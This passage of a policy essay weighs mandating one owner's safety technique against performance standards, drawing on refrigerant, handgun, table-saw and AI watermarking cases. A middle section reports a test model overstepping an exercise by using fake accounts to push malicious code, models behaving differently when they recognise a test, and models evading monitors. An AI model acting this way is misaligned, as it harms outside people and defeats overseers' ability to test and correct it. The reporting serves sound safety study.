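British law already contains a power of this kind. Section 121 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* lets the communications regulator, Ofcom, order a search engine, or a service on which users share content, to use "accredited technology" against terrorist material and child sexual abuse material. Ofcom can do this only if it considers the order necessary and proportionate. Each order, called a technology notice, applies to a single provider, so the power is narrower than an industry-wide rule.

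A notice about terrorist material can cover only what users communicate publicly, while a notice about child abuse material can also cover private communications. For child abuse material, Ofcom also has the option of ordering the provider to use its best efforts to develop or obtain technology that meets the same standards, which would let the provider avoid a particular owner's product.

Ofcom's *Minimum Standards of Accuracy in the Detection of Terrorism and CSEA Content* (2026), the draft it sent to the government in May, describes how accreditation would work. (CSEA stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse.) A developer answers a set of questions about its product and supplies evidence. Ofcom, or a body it appoints, gives each answer 5 points if the evidence is robust and comprehensive, 1 point if it has notable limitations, and none if it is missing or misleading. The questions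 fall under four headings:

- technical performance, which counts for 30% of the overall score and includes how often the product flags innocent material;
- fairness across different groups of people, also 30%;
- robustness, including resistance to deliberate attempts to fool the product, also 30%;
- maintainability, meaning whether the developer can keep the product accurate over time, 10%.

To pass, a product needs at least 60 out of 100 overall and under each heading, at least 80 on measuring its accuracy, and at least 40 on every other objective. The 80 threshold is fairly strict. If there were ten questions on accuracy, a developer with full marks on eight and one point on each of the others would pass with 84, but the same pattern with seven full marks would score 76 and fail. However, Ofcom would grade the quality of the evidence, and the draft doesn't set a minimum share of illegal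 images that a product must catch.

Any technology developer can apply, so the supplier could be a specialist firm or a large platform with its own filter. None of the four headings covers price or license terms. If only one product passed, its owner would be in much the same position as SawStop, unless Ofcom used its second option.

Before Ofcom can issue a notice requiring a provider to use a product, the minister must approve and publish accuracy standards, Ofcom or its appointee must then set up an accreditation process, and developers must apply (Ofcom, 2023, timetable last updated July 2026). The *Online Safety Act 2023* also requires Ofcom to obtain a report from a skilled person and send the provider a warning notice first. The government published the final *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026) on September 4, 2026. Ofcom cannot have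 issued a notice before that date because there was no standard to accredit a product against, and it is very unlikely to have completed all the other steps by late 2026.

Parliament passed the act in October 2023, so the standards alone took almost three years. Settling the terms of a license before mandating the technique may not delay the mandate much, because the regulator has to establish that the technique works anyway and could negotiate with the owner during that time.

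### A refrigerant with two suppliers

The European Union issued a mandate first and dealt with the owners afterward. In 2006 it adopted a directive to reduce the global warming caused by refrigerant leaking from car air conditioners. The directive named no replacement, but it set a limit that R134a, the refrigerant in general use, could not meet. Carmakers turned to R1234yf, a new refrigerant that the American companies Honeywell and DuPont produced under agreements from 2010. HeraldNet's *EU antitrust watchdog eyes DuPont, Honeywell* reported in October 2014 that R1234yf was the only car refrigerant that met the standard at the time.

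The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, opened a case in December 2011 after complaints from the European carmakers' association and two rival chemical companies, Arkema and Mexichem. According to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *European Commission investigates over R1234yf patents*, the Commission was examining whether Honeywell and DuPont's arrangements for developing, licensing and producing the refrigerant R1234yf restricted competition. It was also investigating an allegation that Honeywell had failed to disclose its patents and patent applications while the industry was evaluating the refrigerant. If the allegation was true, carmakers chose R1234yf without knowing how much of it Honeywell owned.

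In October 2014 the Commission sent the companies its formal objections. Its preliminary view was that the 2010 agreements might have limited the refrigerant's availability and technical development, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's *European Commission questions Honeywell/DuPont R1234yf collaboration*. The objections concerned joint production and did not include the allegation about undisclosed patents, as Cooling Post's *Honeywell/DuPont mount antitrust defence* notes.

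The Commission never reached a final decision on whether the companies had broken the law. Cooling Post's *EC ends R1234yf antitrust investigation* reports that the three complainants separately withdrew between April and July 2017 and the Commission then closed the case. The complainants may have withdrawn because their case was weak or because they had reached private settlements, and the closure doesn't show which. In the United States, the FTC closed its own investigation by a vote of 2–0.

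In June 2017, more than a decade after the EU adopted the directive, Arkema filed a new complaint accusing Honeywell of abusing a dominant position. CHEManager (2017) reports that Arkema expected to obtain a worldwide license on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms.

R1234yf widely replaced R134a, so supporters of a mandate can count the directive as a success for the climate. But relying on competition law to deal with the owners later failed. The European case took almost six years and settled nothing, and in the meantime carmakers had to buy the refrigerant on whatever terms they could get. According to Cooling Post, Chemours, which took over DuPont's refrigerant business, was still enforcing its patents on blends containing R1234yf in October 2026, when it confirmed that it had served injunctions on four exhibitors at a German trade fair.

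### A mandate that waited for the first sale

In 2002, New Jersey passed a law on personalized handguns, which fire only for an authorized user and so might stop a child or a thief from firing one. No company was selling such a gun, so the legislature delayed the requirement until some time after one reached the market. Dealers in New Jersey would have to stop selling other handguns, with some exceptions, about three years after the state's attorney general found that personalized ones were on sale anywhere in the United States.

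Under this condition, the first sale of a personalized handgun anywhere in the country would threaten the sale of all conventional handguns in New Jersey. In 2014 shops in California and Maryland were linked to plans to sell the Armatix iP1, a German pistol that fires only when it is near a special watch. Gun owners protested, the Maryland dealer received death threats, and both shops backed away from the plans. Later that year New Jersey's attorney general concluded that the pistol didn't meet the law's definition of a personalized handgun, so the requirement never took effect.

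In 2019 New Jersey replaced the law. Dealers can keep selling conventional handguns, but once a state commission has approved a personalized model, they must stock at least one. The first seller of a personalized handgun no longer triggers a ban on conventional ones.

The old New Jersey law probably wasn't the only reason the guns failed to reach the shops. The iP1 was expensive for a small-caliber pistol, and many buyers doubted that the electronics would work in an emergency. But the protesters cited the law, and its own supporters eventually saw it as an obstacle.

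An AI law could make the same mistake. If it required every developer to match the lowest deception rate any of them had achieved, the others would have reason to dispute that result, and a developer with a promising but costly method would have reason not to finish it. A mandate with a fixed starting date avoids this because it applies whether or not anyone brings a product to market.

### When everyone depends on the same technique

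Some German carmakers, led by Daimler, argued that R1234yf itself was unsafe. If the refrigerant had turned out to have a serious defect, new cars across Europe would have shared it. Any universal technique carries this risk. The risk is greater for AI because someone who finds a way around a filter can publish it, and the same trick may then work on every system that uses the filter.

Whether it is more dangerous for all developers to use the same safeguard depends on the kind of harm. Suppose each of five developers has a safeguard with a 2% chance of failing badly in a given year. If the five safeguards are different and fail independently, the chance that all of them fail in the same year is about three in a billion. If all five developers use the same safeguard, the chance is 2%. Different safeguards are much safer for hospitals, banks and power companies, which could switch to another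 supplier if one model failed.

Someone who wants help making a weapon needs only one safeguard to fail. If five companies use independent safeguards, each with a 2% chance of failing during the year, the chance that at least one fails is about 10%. If they all share one such safeguard, the chance is 2%. A shared safeguard is therefore safer against this threat, provided it is at least as good as the ones it replaces. The argument for a mandate is even stronger if the rivals' own safeguards are worse, as they are in the laboratory's case.

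Ownership adds to the risk of a shared flaw. If the owner keeps the filter's workings secret, fewer outsiders can look for weaknesses, and the companies that must use it have to wait for the owner to fix it. A regulator could require the owner to let independent testers examine the filter and to fix serious flaws by a deadline. It could also make the filter a minimum requirement and let developers keep their own safeguards. An attacker would then have to defeat both, although a developer that had paid for the required filter might not want to pay for a second.

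## The case for requiring a result instead of a technique

A regulator that orders every developer to buy one company's filter becomes responsible for the filter's price and flaws. The regulator could instead limit how often dangerous answers may reach users, and let developers license a filter, build their own or train the model differently. The filter's owner could still charge for it, but a competitor with an equally good method would not have to pay.

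### The American preference for performance standards

In Circular A-119, its guidance on technical standards, the White House budget office (OMB, 2016) already tells US federal agencies to prefer performance standards, which require a result instead of a technique, "where feasible and appropriate". Many standards set results and also name techniques, and the office says agencies should then choose the standard that gives makers the most flexibility.

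The circular cites an executive order on rulemaking and a trade statute that requires agencies to use performance criteria instead of design criteria when appropriate. Trade law covers the subject because a rule that describes a domestic product in detail can keep out a foreign product that works just as well. The Consumer Product Safety Act is stricter. It allows CPSC to write safety standards only as performance requirements or as requirements for warnings and instructions, so the agency could not have ordered saw makers to install SawStop's brake.

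Supporters of performance standards expect that the law won't have to name any company's product, so officials won't have to favor one company or amend the rule when a better technique appears.

The second is that rivals have a reason to invent. Suppose the laboratory from the earlier example charges each rival $500 million a year for its training method. One rival thinks that spending $600 million would give it a 50% chance of developing an alternative, which it could use for three years before both methods are out of date. If the law requires the laboratory's method, the alternative is worth nothing, because the rival would have to keep paying anyway. If the law requires only a low rate of deception, success would save the rival $1.5 billion. The expected saving is therefore $750 million, more than the attempt costs. The prospect of an alternative also limits what the laboratory can charge.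 At $400 million a year, the rival's expected saving would only equal the $600 million cost, so a laboratory that wanted to discourage competitors would have to charge no more than that annual fee.

Car pollution rules produced an alternative of this kind. The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required a 90% cut in carbon monoxide and unburned fuel from new cars by the 1975 model year, without naming a device. Most manufacturers turned to the catalytic converter, which cleans the exhaust after it leaves the engine. Honda redesigned the engine's combustion chamber to burn fuel more completely, and its cars met the 1975 limits without a converter. Honda could comply this way because anyone with a test laboratory could measure what came out of the exhaust pipe.

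### Europe's rule for marking AI content

The most developed rule of this type for AI is Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act. It requires companies that provide generative AI systems to mark the audio, images, video and text these systems produce in a form that software can read, but it doesn't name a technique for doing so. The law sets four requirements for the marks, which must be reliable, robust, effective and interoperable to the extent that technology allows. How much it expects of a company depends on the type of content, the cost, and the "generally acknowledged state of the art".

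The duty has applied since August 2, 2026 to systems that came onto the market on or after that date. An amendment set a deadline of December 2, 2026 for older systems, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026).

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), written by independent experts, gives more detail. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission says about 190 companies and organizations had signed by the end of July. Signatories can rely on the code's measures to show that they comply with the law, while companies that don't sign have to persuade national authorities that their own measures are adequate.

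The code requires both results and techniques. It states that no single kind of mark yet meets all four requirements, so signatories must normally use both signed metadata (information attached to the file) and a watermark. Plain text needs only the watermark because it can't carry metadata, and very short text needs neither. A company may replace these with another technique, or with just one, if it proves on recognized benchmarks that the substitute performs at least as well.

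Until those benchmarks exist, companies may rely on their own documented tests, which the authorities can review. The code lists alterations that a mark should survive, including compression, cropping, and printing and rescanning, but it sets no minimum detection rate.

The code encourages, but does not require, signatories to rely on open standards and help develop new ones. It also lets them buy marking tools from specialist suppliers. According to the European Commission's instructions for signatories, these suppliers may sign the code themselves, whether or not they charge for their tools. Nothing in the code obliges the owner of a marking technique to license it.

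The code's rules on detection are stricter. Each signatory must offer a way to check for its marks, normally for free, though a provider with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use if its detector is expensive to run. By February 2, 2027, signatories must also make their watermark detectors work together, so that a newspaper with a suspicious photograph doesn't have to try every company's detector. They can use a common way of sending queries, a public signal in the content that points to the right detector, a shared detection service, or anything else that works comparably well. Freshfields notes that the second draft had made a publicly readable watermark compulsory for images, audio and video. The final version makes it one option among several, so the drafters moved from requiring a technique toward requiring a result.

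### How a watermark and a signature work

Google's SynthID is among the best-known watermarks. Researchers at Google DeepMind described the version for text in *Nature* in 2024. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Before each token it produces a list of candidates with a probability for each, and SynthID changes how the software picks from that list:

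1. The software combines a secret key with the last few tokens. From these it calculates a score of 0 or 1 for every candidate, and a separate set of scores for each round of a tournament. The scores look random to anyone without the key.
2. It draws a group of candidates at random according to the model's own probabilities, so a likely token may appear several times.
3. It pairs them off. In each pair the candidate with the higher score for that round goes through, and chance decides ties.
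4. The winners meet in further rounds until one is left, and that token goes into the text.

Since every candidate came from the model's own list, the text still reads normally. But the chosen tokens have high scores more often than they would by chance. A detector with the key can check a text without the model by recalculating the scores and averaging them.

A simplified tournament with one round shows why length matters. In ordinary text, about half the tokens score 1. When two different tokens compete, the winner scores 1 three times out of four, since both candidates score 0 only a quarter of the time. If the two draws are the same token half the time, the tournament has no effect in those cases, and the overall share of 1s is halfway between 50% and 75%, or 62.5%. A watermarked text of 200 tokens will then contain about 125 that score 1, a number an unmarked text reaches about once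 in 4,000 tries. At 40 tokens, the watermarked text has about 25, which an unmarked text reaches about once in 13. SynthID gets more evidence from each token by using many rounds, but watermarks in short texts are still difficult to detect. The EU code requires watermarks only in text longer than 200 tokens, and it lets companies restrict their text detectors to expert users while the results remain unreliable.

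Google has released its software for marking text, so other developers can use it with their own keys. Detecting a mark requires the key used to make it, and publishing that key would let people forge the mark or remove it more easily. The developer keeps the key secret and checks texts on request. For images, Google trains one neural network to alter the pixels imperceptibly and another to recognize the alteration. Google lets the public check images through its Gemini app.

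Anyone can check signed metadata without a secret or permission from the company that made the image. The leading specification comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose founders include Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. The software that makes an image calculates a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anything in the file changes. It puts the hash in a record with details such as the name of the AI system, and signs the record with a private key. The matching public certificate can then be used to confirm who signed the record and that nobody has altered the file since. But the record is lost if someone takes a screenshot or uploads the image to a site that strips metadata, while a good watermark survives both.

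The EU code doesn't name C2PA as its required form of metadata, but IPTC, which develops metadata standards for the news industry, says C2PA is the only technology that meets the code's description. The code therefore in effect requires a single technique. This does little harm because anyone can use C2PA's published specification. If one company had owned the only qualifying form of metadata, it could have charged every provider of generative AI in Europe.

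California's AI Transparency Act takes a similar approach. It requires providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in images, video and audio, but not in text. Each disclosure must identify the provider, the system and the time of creation. It must also be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" as far as that is technically feasible, and consistent with widely accepted industry standards. Providers must also offer a free detection tool. The legislature passed the act in 2024, and an amendment in 2025 moved the start date from January 1 to August 2, 2026.

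Both laws suit marking because an inspector can measure the result. The inspector can generate 10,000 images, crop and compress them, mix them with 10,000 photographs, and count the marks the detector misses and the photographs it wrongly flags. Deliberate removal is harder to test because the inspector can try only known attacks.

### A 3.5-millimeter test for an AI filter

A performance standard is only as good as its test. CPSC could propose a limit of 3.5 millimeters because the depth of a cut predicts how badly a person is hurt, and because a saw that stops for a probe will also stop for a finger. An equivalent test for a filter that blocks help with weapons might read as follows:

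> Twenty independent experts, each working 100 hours with the best attack tools available, find no single method that gets detailed answers to eight of ten forbidden questions. The filter also blocks no more than one in 200 harmless requests.

Without the second sentence, a filter that blocked everything would pass, like a saw that never turns on. Developers already run tests of roughly this design, so such a test is practical, though it falls short of the saw test in several ways.

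The length of the test limits what a pass can show. If experts find nothing in 2,000 hours, an inspector can be 95% confident that people with their skills would succeed less than once in about 670 hours. (The usual rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of trials without a failure.) If the public then spends 20,000 hours a month trying to beat the filter, the test result is consistent with as many as 30 successes in the first month, and anyone who posts a successful method online lets others use it. Table saws don't have this problem, because a safety failure on one saw doesn't help people cause failures on others.

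A new AI tool may also let an expert do in an hour what took a day when the regulator wrote the test, so an unchanged filter could pass in January and fail in June. The regulator would have to repeat the test regularly and update the tools the experts use. If it always used the same experts, developers could learn to block their favorite methods without making the filter much stronger.

The threshold of eight questions in ten also leaves a gap. It makes sense if the purpose is to catch methods that defeat the filter in general. But a filter would still pass if a method unlocked only three of the ten questions, and an attacker may need only one of them.

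The test is still useful for comparing filters in the same month under the same conditions. A regulator could use it to set a minimum standard and remove the worst filters from the market. But the regulator could not tell the public that a filter that passed was safe, whereas CPSC could have said that about a saw that passed.

### Models that can recognize a test

A filter test also can't detect a model that causes harm on its own initiative. To test for that, an evaluator gives the model tasks in which it could deceive or disobey its operators and counts how often it does.

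A few test runs are weak evidence that a model is safe. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The model had internet access, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs it took actions beyond the exercise that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In one of those runs it used fake accounts to press a real software developer to accept malicious code. If nine in 43 was the true rate, an evaluator who ran the exercise once had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and one who ran it ten times still had about a 10% chance.

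More runs would solve that problem. An evaluator needs about 300 runs without deception to show with 95% confidence that a model deceives its operators in fewer than one task in 100, and about 30,000 to support the laboratory's claim of one in 10,000. Running that many tests is affordable for short conversations, but expensive when each task takes an AI agent a day.

But no number of test runs is enough if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Newer Claude models misbehaved less in replays of the AISI exercise, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from awareness of the test. A regulator using a pass mark would have passed the newer models without knowing which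 explanation was right.

Car regulators have already dealt with products that behave differently when tested. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had installed software in its diesel cars that recognized the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, which researchers had discovered by driving them with measuring equipment on board. Volkswagen's engineers had installed the software deliberately, and investigators could find it in the code. Similar behavior would be harder to find by inspecting an AI model, because the model can learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, and its weights contain no readable instruction to do so.

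Watching the model at work is the equivalent of driving the car on the road. Developers often use a second AI model to monitor the first by reading its actions and written reasoning. This is becoming less reliable. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), published in December, reports that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. When AISI instructed models to escape from weak simulated enclosures, recent models more often got past a monitor that saw only their actions. AISI says other methods can't yet fully replace reading the written reasoning. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that some of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening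 faster than AISI had expected.

### What experts can conclude without a single test

A regulator could require a developer to argue that its model is safe enough, instead of setting a single test. These arguments, called safety cases, are common in nuclear power and aviation. In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) explain that the developer states an objective, presents evidence that it has met the objective, and specifies the conditions in which the argument holds. The argument has to concern the outcome, so showing that the developer followed a list of good practices is not enough. A safety case is therefore a performance standard in which the developer proposes both the test and the technique.

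Requiring a result avoids naming an owner's method, but it can't supply missing evidence that a system is safe. In one illustration from Buhl and colleagues, a developer must show that its system has less than a one in ten million chance per year of causing an event that kills 1,000 people or more. Nobody could confirm this by watching the system, since 95% confidence would take about 30 million system-years without such an event. The developer would have to reason from what the model can do and how well the safeguards work. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems, and that critics thought safety cases had given false assurance in other industries.

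The best recent example of such an argument is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. It argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that they are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that Anthropic hasn't noticed, and that the company's safeguards would probably limit any damage. (A model is misaligned if it pursues goals its developers did not intend.) One limitation the report lists is that models may recognize tests more often than Anthropic believes.

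METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk of catastrophe was low, but they attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

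The review was fairly light. The reviewers worked only from the internal version of Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even so, the review points to a problem for a performance standard. A saw that is safe only because its motor is weak becomes dangerous when the manufacturer fits a stronger one. The same applies to an AI model that is safe only because its capabilities are limited, and developers release more capable models several times a year.

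Thresholds can be as hard to apply as broad arguments. Well-informed parties can disagree about whether an AI model has crossed one, whereas a measurement can settle whether a cut is deeper than 3.5 millimeters. Anthropic has set an early warning threshold for the point at which AI speeds up its own research dangerously. In November, after a separate review with much more access to company data, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

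More access would help regulators, up to a point. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) set out four levels of assurance for outside audits and judged that the top two were not yet feasible. At the highest level, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues also warned that changes to a model or its software can make an audit's conclusions misleading within days or weeks.

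### How "state of the art" can point to one owner

Lawmakers who can't specify a result often require the "state of the art" instead. The phrase leaves the technique open and raises the standard automatically as techniques improve. It can also make one company's method the expected one without any official choosing it.

The EU's code for general-purpose AI models, published in July 2025, uses the phrase "state of the art" throughout its safety and security chapter, which is meant for providers of the most capable models. Signatories commit to a state-of-the-art safety framework and to evaluations that are at least state of the art. The chapter describes the state of the art as the forefront of research and technology, beyond established best practice.

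Suppose the hypothetical laboratory patents its training method and publishes the results. The state of the art is now one deception in 10,000 tasks. A rival still at one in 100 submits its safety framework, and European officials ask why it accepts a rate a hundred times higher. The rival may answer that its own method works as well in practice, but it can't prove this without a reliable test. It may say the patented method costs too much, but the laboratory's results suggest that a serious developer can afford it. The easiest way for the rival to end the discussion is to take a license. The laboratory would then be in much the same position as SawStop under the table saw rule, though no agency had proposed a mandate, invited public comments or estimated the royalty.

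This is less of a problem for Article 50 because its wording is narrower. It refers to the "generally acknowledged" state of the art and takes cost into account, so a technique that one company keeps secret would hardly count. A patented technique could count, because a patent is public and other researchers can confirm that the invention works.

European pollution law offers a way to limit the problem. Large factories there have to meet standards based on the "best available techniques". A technique counts as available only if it is economically and technically viable for the industry and "reasonably accessible to the operator". An AI rule with the same definition would excuse a rival that couldn't get a license on reasonable terms, so the owner couldn't use the standard to shut out competitors. But by refusing to license, the owner would also lower the standard for everyone else, and the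 public would stay exposed to the more dangerous models.

### Which results a regulator can test now

Most of the harms that developers can already measure occur often, in conditions a tester can reproduce, and without a model or an attacker adapting to the test.

| Harm | Can a test establish the result now? | What the test would miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI images, audio or video that people mistake for real | Yes, for common alterations | New ways to remove the mark |
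| Frequent errors in a defined task, such as summarizing medical records | Yes, on a representative sample | Errors in cases unlike the sample |
| A filter that wrongly blocks harmless requests | Yes | Little, if the sample reflects real use |
| A filter that lets through help with weapons | Partly, for a set amount of effort on a given date | Better attackers, and methods found later |
| Theft of a model's weights | Partly, by hiring people to attempt it | Attackers with more money or inside help |
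| A model that deceives or sabotages its operators | No, if it may recognize the test | Behavior that appears only in real use |
| A rare catastrophe | No | Almost everything, since the event is too rare to observe |

A performance standard can provide both of its promised benefits for the harms in the first three rows. A specialist with a new watermark can test it against the same alterations used to test SynthID and show regulators the results. For filters and protection against weight theft, a regulator could set a minimum level of performance and retest against it every few months.

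Because no test can show conclusively whether a training method prevents deception or catastrophe, a rule that requires a result would in practice favor the technique officials already know. A rival that invents its own method would have to show that it works as well as the laboratory's. CPSC could compare SawStop's saw with Bosch's by running both through the same test, but an AI regulator could not do that with the two training methods. Officials would rely on experience instead, and the laboratory's method would have been in use for longer, on more models, with more published research behind it.

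## The case for a mandate with a promise to license on fair terms

When no test can compare two safety methods, a regulator that wants developers to use the better one may have to name it. It can still limit what the owner charges if it gets a promise first. Under this approach, the regulator adopts the technique only after the owner has promised to license it to every developer on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. Companies that make phones, Wi-Fi equipment and video software have worked with such promises for decades. (American documents often drop the "fair" and write RAND, with the same meaning.)

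### The request to the table saw agency

Stanley Black & Decker, which makes DeWalt table saws, told CPSC that a FRAND commitment from SawStop was "essential" if the agency went ahead with its rule. *Companies Allege SawStop Refused to License Safety Tech* (Stuart, 2024), an article on the tool review site ToolGuyd, quotes the company's comments. Under the commitment, SawStop would have to offer a fair rate on any patents that competitors might need, and give up injunctions against competitors willing to pay that rate. CPSC would not have to decide which patents those were or what the rate should be.

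Grizzly, a smaller manufacturer, gave the agency letters that show why a competitor might want this. In July 2011 Stephen Gass told Grizzly that if it was serious about a license, it should encourage CPSC to adopt new performance standards as soon as possible. In September he explained that SawStop could earn more by selling saws itself than by collecting royalties from Grizzly on the same number. He wrote that a mandate would change that, and that SawStop would then offer "non-discriminatory licenses to all manufacturers". Grizzly asked again in August 2023, and SawStop's chief executive replied, "I don't see a licensing agreement in our near future." Grizzly chose which letters to publish, but the ones it published make Gass's reasoning clear.

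Gass offered less than Stanley Black & Decker wanted. An owner could charge every manufacturer $480 a saw without discriminating, and that was roughly the most profitable royalty for bench saws in the earlier calculation.

Feldman (2023) quoted a 2019 email in which the North American chief executive of SawStop's parent company declined to "craft a workable license structure" until the effort no longer looked futile, meaning until a rule looked likely. Without license terms, CPSC could not estimate the royalty. Feldman asked SawStop for a list of its patents, its licensing history, its settlement with Bosch, and a commitment to license on FRAND terms or for free.

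CPSC could not order SawStop to promise fair license terms, but it could have declined to finish the rule until SawStop did. In 2017 its five commissioners voted unanimously to ask the public whether they should adopt a rule without such a promise, according to CPSC's minutes. CPSC had grounds to insist on one, because its statute requires it to consider how to achieve a rule's purpose while minimizing harm to competition. Its 2023 proposal relied on the three-year delay and new inventions instead of a promise.

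A regulator that refuses to impose a mandate until the owner promises to license on fair terms puts pressure only on an owner that wants the mandate, as SawStop did. The laboratory with the hypothetical training method might not want one. Suppose its four rivals each have revenue of $10 billion a year, and a fair royalty is 1%. A mandate would bring the laboratory $400 million a year. If its reputation as the safest developer already earns it $600 million a year in extra profit, it would earn more by refusing to make the promise and forgoing the mandate. The regulator would then have to do without the method or license it without the laboratory's consent.

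### How standards bodies get the promise

Standards bodies deal with the same problem whenever they choose a technology for phones or video. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, in *Microsoft Corp. v. Motorola, Inc* (2013), described how the process works at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and similar organizations:

1. **Disclosure.** The body asks companies to identify, as early as possible, any patents that a draft standard might require. The engineers who write the draft usually don't know.
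2. **Promise.** The owner fills in a form with three options. It can license the patent for free, license it on RAND terms, or decline to commit itself.
3. **Adoption.** If the owner declines, the ITU's policy is that the standard must not depend on the patent. Otherwise the body can adopt the technology.
4. **Negotiation.** The body leaves the royalty to the owner and each user.
5. **Litigation.** If they can't agree, a court can decide what the promise requires and set a rate.

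A standard-essential patent covers technology that a product must use to comply with a standard. The court cited a list of more than 2,400 such patents for H.264, a video standard that Microsoft's products used.

American courts treat the owner's promise to license on fair terms as a contract with the standards body, and any company that uses the standard can enforce it. English courts have reached a similar result for mobile phone patents by applying French law, which governs promises to the European standards body for telecommunications.

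The American National Standards Institute has a comparable procedure for safety standards. Under its patent policy, which UL follows, a standards developer that learns of an essential patent must get either a disclaimer or a licensing promise from the patent's owner. If UL's members had voted for active injury mitigation in 2015 or 2016, UL would probably have needed SawStop's promise before adopting the standard, whereas CPSC's own rulemaking had no such requirement.

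### Hold-up and hold-out

The promise is meant to prevent hold-up, in which the owner of a technique uses a standard or mandate to charge more than the technique was worth before anyone had to use it. The lawyer Matthieu Dhenne traces hold-up to the dependence that a standard creates, and treats the promise as a counterweight, in a book reviewed in Comparative Patent Remedies' *Dhenne on A Contractual Theory of FRAND* (2026).

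Suppose the laboratory and a specialist firm sell equally good filters. The specialist charges $20 million a year, and the laboratory's filter saves each developer $10 million a year in computing costs, so the laboratory can charge at most $30 million a year. If a regulator requires the laboratory's filter by name, a developer that refuses to pay must withdraw its models. A developer that earns $1 billion a year from those models would pay almost that much to keep them on the market. Nearly all of that price would come from the mandate, since the filter itself is no better than before.

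Companies that use the technology can exploit the system too, by delaying payment for it, a tactic called hold-out. If the worst a court will do is order a company to pay the royalty it already owed, delay costs it little, and a small owner may run out of money first. Alston & Bird's *Renewed U.S. Interest in Injunctive Relief for Patent Infringement* (2026) gives the example of Wilus, a Korean research laboratory that sued over Wi-Fi patents in Texas. Wilus told the court that the defendants' delay had diverted money from its research, and that other companies usually refuse to take a license until such a lawsuit ends.

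### What Motorola asked for and what the court allowed

In October 2010 Motorola offered Microsoft licenses to two sets of patents, one for Wi-Fi and one for video compression. For each set, it wanted 2.25% of the price of the finished product, such as a whole game console. Microsoft sued less than two weeks later, arguing that the offers broke Motorola's promises.

To set a reasonable rate, Judge James Robart imagined a negotiation between the two companies. He considered how important Motorola's patents were to each standard, and how important the standard was to Microsoft's products. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Provides Guidance on RAND Licensing Obligations* explains that the imagined negotiation had to take place before the standards bodies adopted the technology, so that Motorola gained nothing from Microsoft's later dependence on it. Robart also wanted to avoid royalty stacking, in which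 the combined demands of many patent owners exceed the profit on a product. If 45 owners had each asked for 2.25%, their royalties would have exceeded the price of the console.

He set the rate at 3.471 cents for each Xbox for the Wi-Fi patents and 0.555 cents per unit for the video patents. Motorola's request for the Wi-Fi patents would have come to $4.50 on a $200 console, about 130 times the court's Wi-Fi rate. Courthouse News put Motorola's total demand at $4 billion, while the law firm Amster, Rothstein & Ebenstein calculated that the court's rates came to about $1.8 million for Microsoft. An appeals court upheld the decision in 2015.

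The owner of a required safety technique would probably do much better than Motorola, whose patents contributed only a little to standards that included many other inventions. SawStop's brake, or the laboratory's training method, would be the whole reason for the mandate.

Robart's imaginary negotiation is also harder to apply to safety. Saw manufacturers turned the brake down before any mandate existed, which suggests it was worth very little to them. But CPSC valued the injuries a brake prevents at about $3,153 per bench saw. A court could defend almost any royalty between those extremes. It might do better to ask what a competitor would have to spend to develop an equally good technique, since a well-informed buyer with time to invent one would pay no more than that. A regulator could write that measure into the promise before adopting the technique.

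### When an owner can stop sales

An owner that can take a rival's product off the market during a dispute has much more bargaining power than one that can only sue for money. American courts once granted permanent injunctions in more than 90% of cases where they found that a company had infringed a valid patent. In *eBay Inc. v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court held that an owner must first meet the usual test for an injunction, which includes showing harm that money can't repair.

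Alston & Bird cite a study that found injunctions fell after the decision by 91.2% for patent owners that make no products of their own and by 66.7% for companies that do. As of March 2026, no owner of a standard-essential patent had won an injunction in an American court since the decision.

That protects the laboratory's rivals less than it seems to. The laboratory sells its own models, so it could argue that it was losing customers, which is easier to present as irreparable harm than unpaid royalties. An owner can also go to the International Trade Commission, which grants import bans under its own statute and barred Bosch's saw 11 years after *eBay*. Stanley Black & Decker's comments mentioned both injunctions and import bans, and a useful promise would have to cover both.

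Europe's highest court set out a procedure for both sides in a 2015 case about patents on the mobile standard LTE. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-170/13 Huawei Technologies Co. Ltd v ZTE Corp* (2015), an owner that has promised FRAND terms and dominates its market can seek an injunction without abusing that position if:

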